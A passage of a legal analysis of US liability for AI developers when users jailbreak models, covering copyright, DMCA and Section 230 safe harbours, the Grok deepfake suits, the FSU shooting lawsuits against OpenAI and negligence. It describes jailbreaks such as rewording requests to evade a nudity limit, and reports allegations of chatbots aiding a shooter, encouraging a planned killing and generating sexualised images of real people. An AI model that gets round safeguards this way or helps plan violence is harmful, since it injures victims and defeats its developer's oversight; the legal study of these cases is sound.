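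Warner alleges that Midjourney neither rejects infringing prompts nor meaningfully screens its outputs. If that is true, the case will concern a company that never used its power to block infringement, and may not settle whether a company is vicariously liable when it uses that power and a jailbreak defeats it.

### Models the developer cannot supervise

The developer of an open-weight model has a much stronger defence on control. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer cannot see the prompts, filter the text or close an account. In a similar case in 2004, the Ninth Circuit held that Grokster and StreamCast were not vicariously liable because they could not supervise people who exchanged files directly with one another. The court considered it irrelevant that the companies might have upgraded software already on users' computers. The Supreme Court later ruled on inducement but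 did not decide the vicarious claim.

Vicarious liability requires both the right and the ability to supervise. Some open-weight licences forbid unlawful use and let the developer withdraw permission, which a claimant could compare with Disney's right to cancel its contracts in *Rearden*. But Disney knew who its contractor was and could stop the work, while the developer of a downloaded model may not know who is using it and cannot switch it off. Profit would also be hard to prove if the model was free, although *Napster* suggests that a company can benefit from a growing number of users before it has any revenue.

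This defence is available to the developer but not to a deployer that runs the open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. Although that deployer did not train the model, it has the same control as a developer that hosts its own. If it charges by use, it also receives the kind of fee that Judge Lee considered a direct benefit.

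## US safe harbours: whether an AI output counts as the user's content

A safe harbour may protect a developer that would otherwise be liable. Section 512 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) limits liability for copyright infringement. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act blocks many other claims over what people post online. Congress wrote both for companies that carry or store other people's material, so an AI developer has to persuade a court that its model's output is other people's material.

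### What Section 512 protects

Section 512 protects four activities rather than whole companies, so a company could be protected for one part of its business but not another.

| Activity | Typical provider | Could it cover a chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting material, 512(a) | An internet provider such as Cox | Unlikely, because the provider must pass on material without changing it |
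| Temporary caching, 512(b) | A network that keeps copies of popular web pages | Unlikely, because somebody else must have put the material online |
| Storing material at a user's direction, 512(c) | A video-sharing site | The developer's best argument |
| Linking to material, 512(d) | A search engine | Perhaps the links in an answer, but not the text the model writes |

A company that qualifies pays no damages for infringement, whether direct or secondary, though a court can still issue a limited injunction.

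A company that stores users' material must register an agent to receive complaints. A copyright owner's notice must identify the work and the infringing copy, with enough detail for the company to find the copy, and the company must then remove it promptly. If the user objects, the company normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

The company must also act without a notice if it knows of an infringement or is aware of facts that make one obvious. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that the knowledge or awareness must be of particular infringing items, so a general awareness that users infringe is not enough. A developer that knew of a jailbreak for extracting novels would not have to search every saved conversation for them, but it would have to remove the text if an employee opened a conversation and found most of a novel in it.

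Under Section 512(m), a company does not have to monitor its service to be protected. This gives it a slight reason not to look, since it may have to remove what it finds. Removing a saved conversation would be easy for an AI developer. Stopping the model from producing the same text again is harder, but a takedown notice does not require that.

A storage company loses its protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. That resembles the test for vicarious liability, but *Viacom* requires more control than the power to remove material, which every host has. AI developers could easily fail this condition because they influence what the model produces as well as what stays on the server.

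All four kinds of provider must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out. The U.S. Supreme Court notes that Cox could not use the safe harbour against Sony because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the period in dispute. In that decision, the Fourth Circuit found that Cox had not reasonably enforced its policy. An AI developer would need to act against customers who repeatedly extract protected books, but would not need to treat everyone who jailbreaks the model as an infringer, since many jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright.

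### Generating a picture and storing it

The developer in case A would argue that the user asked for the novel, the system responded automatically, and the text stayed in the user's saved conversations. Courts have read storage "at the direction of a user" broadly. In *Viacom*, the phrase covered converting videos into other formats and playing them back, because those steps gave people access to what users had uploaded.

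But YouTube's users had uploaded the videos, whereas the user in case A supplied only prompts and the model produced the novel. And the novelist is complaining about copying that occurred when the model produced the text, before anyone stored it. Even if a court treated the user as the copier, as in *Cablevision*, it would have to read "storage" very broadly to include making the copy.

Hosting an output is different from generating it. If a Midjourney user generates a picture of Darth Vader and then chooses to display it in a public gallery, the company is storing it at the user's direction, much as a photo-sharing site would. Its claim to protection is weaker if it publishes every picture by default or if employees choose which to feature. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a website might lose protection for posts that its moderators had reviewed and approved,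 if the moderators were acting as its agents.

Midjourney's argument that the studios should have sent takedown requests therefore makes sense for the gallery, but it doesn't answer their complaint about generation. Removing one picture of Darth Vader doesn't stop the model from generating another, and nobody can give the location of a picture that doesn't exist yet. The studios also can't report pictures that users keep private. Copyright owners don't have to send a notice before suing. Not receiving one doesn't qualify a company for the safe harbour, though it may help a company that already qualifies.

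### Whether Cox left the safe harbour with a purpose

The DMCA protects providers from liability if they act against infringers, which is useful only if they might otherwise be liable. Justice Sotomayor argued that the majority in *Cox* had consigned the safe harbour "to obsolescence" by limiting contributory liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement. Cox's own lawyer had accepted at oral argument that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect under such a rule.

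In a footnote, Sotomayor rejected the argument that providers still need the safe harbour against claims of inducement and tailoring. A provider that promotes its service to infringers, or designs it for them, can hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against infringement, so the safe harbour would not protect it.

Justice Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and does not make anyone liable. He relied on Section 512(l), under which a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbour cannot count against its argument that it did not infringe. This shows that Cox was not liable merely because it had lost the safe harbour, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered internet providers a defence they did not need. Sotomayor's argument is stronger on that point.

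Her charge of obsolescence is fair for internet providers, which rarely copy anything themselves and face little risk of vicarious liability if they charge flat fees. It is less fair for companies that host material, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims, which Section 512 also covers and *Cox* did not change. Twitter faced both in *Grecco* after it allegedly ignored a photographer's notices, so a developer with a public gallery still has a good reason to honour notices. When a model generates a novel or a picture, the developer may face the same kinds of claim but is unlikely to be able to use the safe harbour.

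### Section 230 and the creator of the content

Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied, usually a user. This protection could block many of the civil claims in case B. It does not apply to federal intellectual property claims or federal criminal prosecutions, so it cannot help the developer in case A.

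Section 230, unlike Section 512, does not require a provider to remove content after a complaint to keep its protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit protected AOL even though AOL had allegedly been slow to remove false posts about a man who had complained. If an AI output counted as the user's content, a developer could therefore be protected even after the victim had reported the output.

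But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is an information content provider. Section 230 therefore doesn't protect the developer if it helped create the picture, even if the user helped too. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a ruling that applied this definition to the data company LiveRamp. The court refused to protect LiveRamp because it was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers in its marketplace.

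In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection for content it helps make unlawful. The site required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, which allegedly violated housing law. The court refused to protect the site for asking these questions or for using the answers to filter listings, but it did protect the site for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

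### The effect of a jailbreak

The developer has its best argument for protection when the user jailbreaks the model. In case B, the user chose the victim, asked for a sexual image of her and worked round a refusal. The unlawful idea came entirely from the user, and the developer had tried to stop it. The developer would compare its model to the comments box. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" if a user deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards.

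The comparison works well when nearly all the content is the user's, as when a user types a libel and gets a model to translate it. It works less well when the user asks for a frank biography and the model invents a crime.

An image generator is closer to the biography than to a comments box, which adds nothing to what people type in it. In case B the user supplies a request and perhaps a clothed photograph, and the model supplies the naked body that makes the picture harmful. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), from one of the lawsuits over xAI's chatbot Grok, similarly argues that a user controls none of the steps after the prompt, so the result is "the model's own creation".

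Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not cover a chatbot's output. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during an oral argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Neither view binds a court. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators, though he says this has no clear precedent. But Section 230 does not protect a party from liability for content it is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". If "in part" has its ordinary meaning, a developer responsible for co-creating a picture would not be protected.

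The case against Section 230 protection seems stronger, at least for pictures. Miers's point is about fault, which a court can consider when deciding whether a developer was negligent. But Section 230 depends on who created the content, and a developer has still supplied the picture when a jailbreak defeats its safeguards, even if they were excellent.

A victim may also be able to avoid the question of authorship by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had published. The Third Circuit treats claims over the commercial use of a person's likeness as intellectual property claims, which Section 230 does not block. The Ninth Circuit exempts only federal intellectual property claims, so a victim who relies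 on California's likeness law may still face a Section 230 defence there.

### Rulings on chatbots in 2025 and 2026

No court seems to have squarely decided whether Section 230 covers what a generative model produces. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no ruling that explicitly extended the protection that far, and the best-known chatbot cases of 2025 did not test the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had been using Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims proceed in May 2025, but the defendants had relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. The judge also kept the company's two founders in the lawsuit, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on the mother's case. Also in May 2025, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, on ordinary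 defamation grounds.

In more recent decisions, courts have been increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the first stage of a lawsuit, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* distinguishes between using AI to moderate users' posts, which Section 230 may protect, and using it to revise or enhance them, which Section 230 may not protect. The firm advises companies to keep hosting users' content separate from generating content.

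A developer that loses this argument early may have to wait a long time to appeal. In *CA v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection, holding that Meta had no right to appeal before the end of the case. AI developers sued in California can expect the same treatment. Some will probably settle rather than go through a trial before they can appeal, which would leave it unsettled for longer whether an AI output counts as the user's content.

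### The Grok images

The lawsuits over Grok may force a court to decide whether an AI output counts as the user's content. Grok works in its own app and also replies to posts on the social network X. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for the plaintiff in *Doe v. xAI*, describes a feature that xAI opened to all X users in December 2025. They could tag @grok under a person's photograph and ask for an altered version, which the @grok account then posted publicly.

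The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Doe's lawyers cite an estimate by *The New York Times* that at least 41% of them were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the share of sexualised images of men, women or children at 65%.

Doe, who lives in South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She says X refused to remove it at first and took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. Her claims against xAI include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, commercial use of her likeness and defamation.

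Only some of the images in the wider dispute involved anything like a jailbreak:

| Images | What the user allegedly did | Was there a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Bikini pictures on X, including Doe's | Tagged @grok and asked | No |
| Topless videos of Taylor Swift, August 2025 | Used Grok without asking it to undress her | No |
| Nearly nude pictures on X | Asked for transparent bikinis to avoid a limit on full nudity | Arguably |
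| Images in xAI's own lawsuits against users | Evaded Grok's blocks | Yes, according to xAI |

xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode as a benefit of its more expensive subscriptions. Its published instructions to the model also allegedly said that, by default, there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". If so, users who asked for such pictures were using Grok as xAI had set it up.

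The transparent bikinis are harder to classify. Users reworded their requests and got roughly what the limit on nudity was supposed to prevent, which fits the definition of a jailbreak. But the safeguard was weak, because users could get around it by asking for a thinner fabric.

xAI has since presented itself as a victim of such users. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Suing users supports the argument that they are the real creators. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out, however, that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had himself promoted the trend of undressing people. Evidence that one user evaded Grok's blocks in any case says little about Doe's picture, for which nobody allegedly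 had to evade anything.

Other plaintiffs sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images made from photographs of three girls in Tennessee. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that the perpetrator used another company's app, which had licensed Grok, but that xAI's servers produced the images. If so, the other company's involvement gives xAI little help under Section 230, because xAI's own model created the content.

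In an amended complaint, Lieff Cabraser also named Stability AI, whose open-weight models allegedly became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps. Because Stability AI did not run those apps, it can more easily deny creating the pictures they produced. But Section 230 protects only providers and users of online services, and Stability AI may struggle to show that it was providing one when it published a model for others to download.

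None of these lawsuits appears to have produced a ruling on Section 230 yet. In late September 2026 a judge refused to pause the women's class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If xAI raises Section 230 against Doe, it will have a weak case, because Grok made the picture and xAI's own account posted it. X would probably be protected if a user had made the picture with another company's software and uploaded it.

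### Case B and the new laws on intimate images

The model in case B refused at first, unlike Grok in Doe's case. That refusal should help its developer more in defending a negligence claim than in claiming Section 230 protection. If the user then posts the picture on a social network, Section 230 will usually protect the network from the victim's civil claims. The developer is therefore easier to sue than the network, even though the network may have shown the picture to far more people.

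Congress has partly filled that gap with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to hosting images rather than generating them. It is also limited to nudity and sexual conduct, so it may not cover a picture like Doe's.

Minnesota went further by prohibiting companies, from 1 August 2026, from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. Penalties could reach $500,000 per violation (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment, supported by the US Justice Department. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, noting that the state had decided it was not enough to act against users after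 the images had circulated.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put Minnesota's AI nudification ban on hold while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The White House wants to restrict such laws more generally. Its proposed framework, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, would bar states from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models.

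xAI told the Eighth Circuit that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If the Minnesota law survives, a developer in case B could argue that it did not "allow" a picture that its safeguards were meant to block. The state could reply that a company allows whatever its product will still do after a little persuasion, and a court would then have to decide how good the safeguards needed to be.

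## Aiding and abetting a user's crime

The hacked company in case C has no copyright claim, because the user broke into its network rather than copying its work. If it wants to hold the developer liable for the user's wrong, the nearest equivalent of contributory infringement is civil aiding and abetting. The same doctrine applies when a chatbot helps someone plan a shooting or write the emails for a fraud. *Cox* limited contributory liability only in copyright, so what a developer knew about a user can still matter in an aiding and abetting claim.

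### Knowledge and substantial assistance

US courts often take the rule from Section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under this rule, a person is liable for harm that someone else causes if he knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". The claimant therefore has to prove that the user committed a tort, that the developer knew about it, and that the developer gave substantial help or encouragement.

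The user's tort is easy to prove in case C, and the help may be too if the model wrote working attack code for someone who could not have written it himself. Knowledge is much harder to prove. Fraud victims have the same difficulty when they sue the fraudster's bank, because courts usually require proof that the bank actually knew of the fraud, and suspicious transfers alone are rarely enough.

### Social networks and gun makers

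In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit members, raise money and spread propaganda. The family said that the companies knew this, that their algorithms promoted the material, and that they had done too little to find and remove it.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not aiding and abetting, which requires a defendant to consciously and culpably take part in a wrong to help it succeed. The family had not alleged that the platforms gave ISIS "special treatment". The link between the platforms' services and the attack was also too weak to suggest that the companies meant to help with it.

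In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers over guns that reached Mexican drug cartels through unlawful sales in the United States. The Court had "little doubt" that the manufacturers knew some of these sales took place, but Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales that the manufacturers had assisted. A claimant who makes such a general accusation has to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", and Mexico could not. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

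Every large AI developer is in a similar position to the gun makers, because it knows that some of its users commit crimes but rarely knows which ones. The comparison is closest when users get the model through another company and never deal with the developer.

Both cases interpreted federal statutes, one on terrorism and the other on lawsuits against the gun industry. A state court applying its own tort law could therefore be more generous to victims. But the Supreme Court drew on the common law in both cases, so developers will cite them.

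### Near-certain knowledge of a specific crime

Justice Sotomayor would have applied aiding and abetting in *Cox*, and her opinion explains when a court can infer the necessary intent from what a defendant knew. She relies on another part of the Restatement, which treats a person as intending a result if he acts knowing that it is "certain, or substantially certain" to follow.

Her example is someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. A court could find that the supplier intentionally aided the shooting, even if he did not want anyone to be shot.

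The inference requires fairly specific knowledge. According to Sotomayor, the defendant must in most cases at least know who is committing the wrong, and indifference to what customers do is not enough. The knowledge must also come before the help, as in her example, where the person knows about the shooting before he hands over the gun. A developer that discovers an attack only afterwards cannot have meant to help with it.

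Sotomayor wrote for a minority of the Court, and the majority did not discuss how aiding and abetting works outside copyright. Still, her account fits the two earlier cases well, because neither Twitter nor the gun makers were nearly certain that a particular customer was about to commit a particular crime.

### The Florida State University lawsuits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the shooting, had allegedly been using ChatGPT for months. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Her *Complaint* also names Ikner as a defendant.

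Several survivors, including Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, have also sued. According to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) includes a claim for aiding and abetting, along with six claims about careless or defective design, missing warnings and similar failures. It describes long conversations between Ikner and ChatGPT about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. Mall alleges that Ikner uploaded photographs of his guns and that ChatGPT identified them, explained how they worked, and told him when the student union was busiest and how many victims would attract national news coverage. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would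 happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter.

Some of this help may have made no difference. According to Mall, ChatGPT explained how to operate a shotgun shortly before the attack, but the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner used a pistol instead. The information about the student union looks more useful, since the shooting began just before noon, during the hours that ChatGPT had allegedly told him were busy.

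Mall alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions and that OpenAI had been loosening the model's refusals since May 2024. Her account of the conversations does not include a jailbreak.

The lack of a jailbreak may help OpenAI contest the knowledge element. Plenty of students might ask when the student union is busy, and a question that the model answers gives the company little reason to look at the account. A user who keeps rewording his request after several refusals leaves a much more suspicious record.

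Florida has also sued OpenAI, and NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. But PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten legal claims, including negligence, defective design and misrepresentation, and aiding and abetting is not among them. The case may therefore do little to clarify the doctrine. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

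In September 2026, OpenAI moved to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Chabba's widow responded in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No judge appears to have ruled on the motion yet.

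*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) gives the widow's argument some support. Relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, and the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the claimants must still prove what it knew and intended.

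### Help written for one user

ChatGPT's alleged connection to the shooting is much closer than Twitter's connection to the nightclub attack in *Taamneh*. Twitter hosted posts that ISIS and its followers had written, whereas ChatGPT wrote new answers to one man's questions. Mall adds that ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, let it use what he had said in earlier conversations. A court might well consider this help substantial.

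Section 876(b) also covers encouragement, which a chatbot can give. Krook discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot answered, "That's very wise", and later assured him that he could do it. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not focus on whether Replika was liable. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

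ChatGPT tailors its answers to every user, so tailoring them to a gunman, as it would to a student revising for an exam, is not special treatment. In Twitter's case, special treatment would have meant giving ISIS something that other users did not get. The gun makers likewise won partly because Mexico had not alleged that they treated unlawful buyers differently. A developer with working safeguards gives suspected criminals less help than its other customers.

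Tailored answers therefore make it easier to prove that the developer's help was substantial, but they are weak evidence that the developer meant to help a criminal. Mall's complaint that OpenAI made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable has the same weakness. OpenAI made that choice for all its users, so it is better evidence of bad design than of an intention to assist Ikner.

### Whether the company knows what users tell the model

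A human adviser in Ikner's alleged conversations would have known a lot about him. Mall quotes Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Uthmeier is considering criminal charges against OpenAI and that his office has demanded documents about how the company trains its models to handle threats.

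Krook explains that the law does not recognise an AI system as having a guilty mind, so the claimant has to prove that the company knew. A company normally counts as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but employees do not read most ChatGPT conversations.

Mall alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of Ikner's intention through his chat logs. But she also alleges that ChatGPT failed to pass the conversations on for human review, which suggests that nobody at OpenAI had read them. If so, her claim depends on treating OpenAI as knowing the text stored on its servers.

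That would extend the meaning of knowledge a long way. By the same reasoning, an email provider would know about every fraud its customers discussed by email. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool rather than a person also favours OpenAI, although that case concerned a different law.

The argument for attributing knowledge to a company is stronger when software it built specifically to detect dangerous users flags one. A company that replaces its human reviewers with software and then ignores the alerts should not be better off than one whose employees read them.

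Mall's alternative claim, that OpenAI was wilfully blind, partly addresses this problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A developer that switched off the alerts for a lucrative customer it suspected of fraud might meet that test, but one that merely has too many conversations to read would not.

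Employees review some conversations. Mall quotes an OpenAI policy under which the company sends conversations to a small team when it detects users planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Once a reviewer reads such a conversation, the company has knowledge in the ordinary sense.

According to Mall, OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten users who had written about extreme violence, and senior leaders decided not to report most of them. One of these users was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. These allegations suggest that OpenAI's staff can learn a lot about a particular user, but the meeting took place after the Florida shooting, so it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner.

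Aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act, so a company does not aid and abet an attack merely by failing to tell the police. A claimant would have to show that the company kept assisting the user after it learned what he planned. A failure to warn fits better under negligence, if the company had a duty to warn.

### Case C with an unknown user

Suppose nobody at the developer in case C had heard of the user before the break-in. He jailbroke the model, obtained attack code and used it. The hacked company can prove that he committed a tort and that the model helped him substantially. Its claim against the developer for aiding and abetting should still fail, because the developer knew only that some of its users were hackers.

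The hacked company could instead try to prove pervasive and systemic assistance, which does not require a specific crime. It would need evidence that the developer had courted hackers or given them something other users did not get. The model's initial refusal suggests the opposite. The company might find internal tests showing that the jailbreak worked, but these would prove only that an attack was possible, not that the developer knew this user was about to carry one out.

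### Case C after the developer flags the account

Now suppose the developer's monitoring software flags the account a week before the break-in. An employee reads the conversations and sees that the user has jailbroken the model, stolen passwords and named the company he is attacking. The employee leaves the account open because the customer spends a lot of money, and the model continues to write code for the attack.

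These facts are much closer to handing over the gun. The developer may not know the user's real name, but it knows which customer is planning the attack and against whom. That is far more than Cox could learn from a notice about an internet connection. If the employee was nearly certain that the attack would go ahead, a court could infer that the developer intended to help.

The developer would argue that leaving an account open is only a failure to act, like Twitter's failure to remove ISIS accounts. But its servers kept producing new attack code after the employee had read the conversations, so the developer was still helping a person it knew was attacking someone. The claim would be strongest for the code written after the review, since the developer did not know about the attack when it provided the earlier help. No court seems to have decided whether automated answers count as an affirmative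 act for this purpose.

Most flagged accounts will be less clear than this one. Companies hire security experts to attack their networks to find weaknesses, and an expert's conversation with the model may look much like a criminal's. Even a jailbreak does not prove criminal intent, because an expert may use one when the model refuses legitimate security work. If the employee thinks only that the user is probably a criminal, leaving the account open may be careless, but it is difficult to call it aiding and abetting.

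In the clearer case, the developer could still cite its refusal training and terms of use. These would probably defeat a contributory copyright claim, but they would be a much weaker defence against a claim of aiding and abetting, because the employee had seen this user get past the refusals and let him carry on.

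## Negligence and defective design when a user defeats the safeguards

Carelessness is enough for negligence, and a developer that leaves a suspicious account open may be careless. The claimant in case C doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted the break-in or knew about this user. By contrast, contributory copyright liability now requires intent, and aiding and abetting usually requires knowledge of a particular wrong. Negligence and defective design are therefore the main claims left against a developer that knew about jailbreaks in general and did too little about them.

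These claims are more useful in cases B and C than in case A, because federal copyright law overrides most state-law claims that are really about copying. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the injury.

### Who the developer owes a duty to

Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty already covers AI developers. It doesn't come from a contract, so a developer can owe it to a hospital that has never used the model.

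The duty is much narrower for emotional harm and purely financial loss. This is a serious obstacle to a claim in case B, where the harm is mostly distress, and possibly in case C, if the break-in cost the company money without damaging its property. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover models that behave much as a criminal or intentional wrongdoer would. Generating a sexual picture of a real person might qualify, but his own examples involve models that misbehave without a user pushing them to, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer.

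A court can also rule, as a matter of policy, that there is no duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences, even though it is obvious that some will drive badly.

Some claims allege that a developer failed to report a dangerous user, rather than that its model gave harmful answers. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2026). They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and should have told the authorities. US law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. California, for example, has required psychotherapists to protect a patient's intended victims since *Tarasoff* in 1976. A chatbot company's relationship with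 a user is much looser than a therapist's with a patient, but the flag on the shooter's account helps the families' case.

### What reasonable care requires

A developer breaches its duty if it is less careful than a reasonable developer would be. Courts consider industry practice, expert opinion and relevant statutes, and often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Applied to an extra filter, the formula compares the burden of adding it with the amount by which it would reduce expected harm.

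The numbers in this example are invented. A developer could add a filter for attack code at a total cost of $5 million a year. The developer would pay $2 million to run it, and users would lose $3 million worth of legitimate security work that the filter blocked by mistake. Every year 1,000 people try a known jailbreak to get help with a break-in. It works for 20% of them, and the filter would cut that to 5%, stopping 150 people. Half of those could get the same help elsewhere, so the filter makes a difference to 75. If those 75 would each have caused $100,000 of damage on average, the filter prevents $7.5 million of harm a year and is worth its cost.

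| Situation (invented figures) | Jailbreak success, without and with the filter | Users who could get the same help elsewhere | Harm prevented | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20%, 5% | 50% | $7.5 million | Yes |
| Existing refusals are stronger | 8%, 2% | 50% | $3 million | No |
| The jailbreak usually beats the filter too | 20%, 16% | 50% | $2 million | No |
| Stronger refusals, but help is scarce elsewhere | 8%, 2% | 10% | $5.4 million | Yes |
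| Help is easy to find elsewhere | 20%, 5% | 90% | $1.5 million | No |

Showing that a jailbreak often works is not enough to prove negligence. The claimant must also identify a precaution that would have stopped a good share of the attempts, and that precaution matters more if the model offers help that is hard to find elsewhere. A developer whose model is far better at hacking than rival models should expect to spend more on safeguards.

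Developers could abuse the argument that a hacker would have found the same help elsewhere. If ten companies leave the same gap, each can say that the other nine would have helped the hacker, and nobody has to close it. A court doesn't have to accept this argument, since Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

No jury will get figures as tidy as these. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The developer's test results may show how often a jailbreak works, but the claimant has to obtain them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability properly. It proposes documentation requirements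 that draw on nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields.

### Whether the missing safeguard mattered

The hacked company in case C must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the break-in. The claim fails if the user's jailbreak would have beaten the extra filter as well, or if the user would have got the same code from another model and done the same damage.

According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers because models are so opaque. It may be hard to show, for instance, that more testing would have led the developer to change the model. The effect of a missing filter is easier to assess, because if the developer kept the conversation, an expert can run it through the filter and see whether it is blocked. With an open-weight model, there may be no record of the conversation, and the victim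 may struggle even to prove which model the hacker used.

### The jailbreak as a superseding cause

The developer's next defence is that the user's crime was a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability even if it had been careless. The user chose the victim, used deceptive prompts to get past the model's refusals and ran the code, so the developer would argue that the law should hold only the user responsible.

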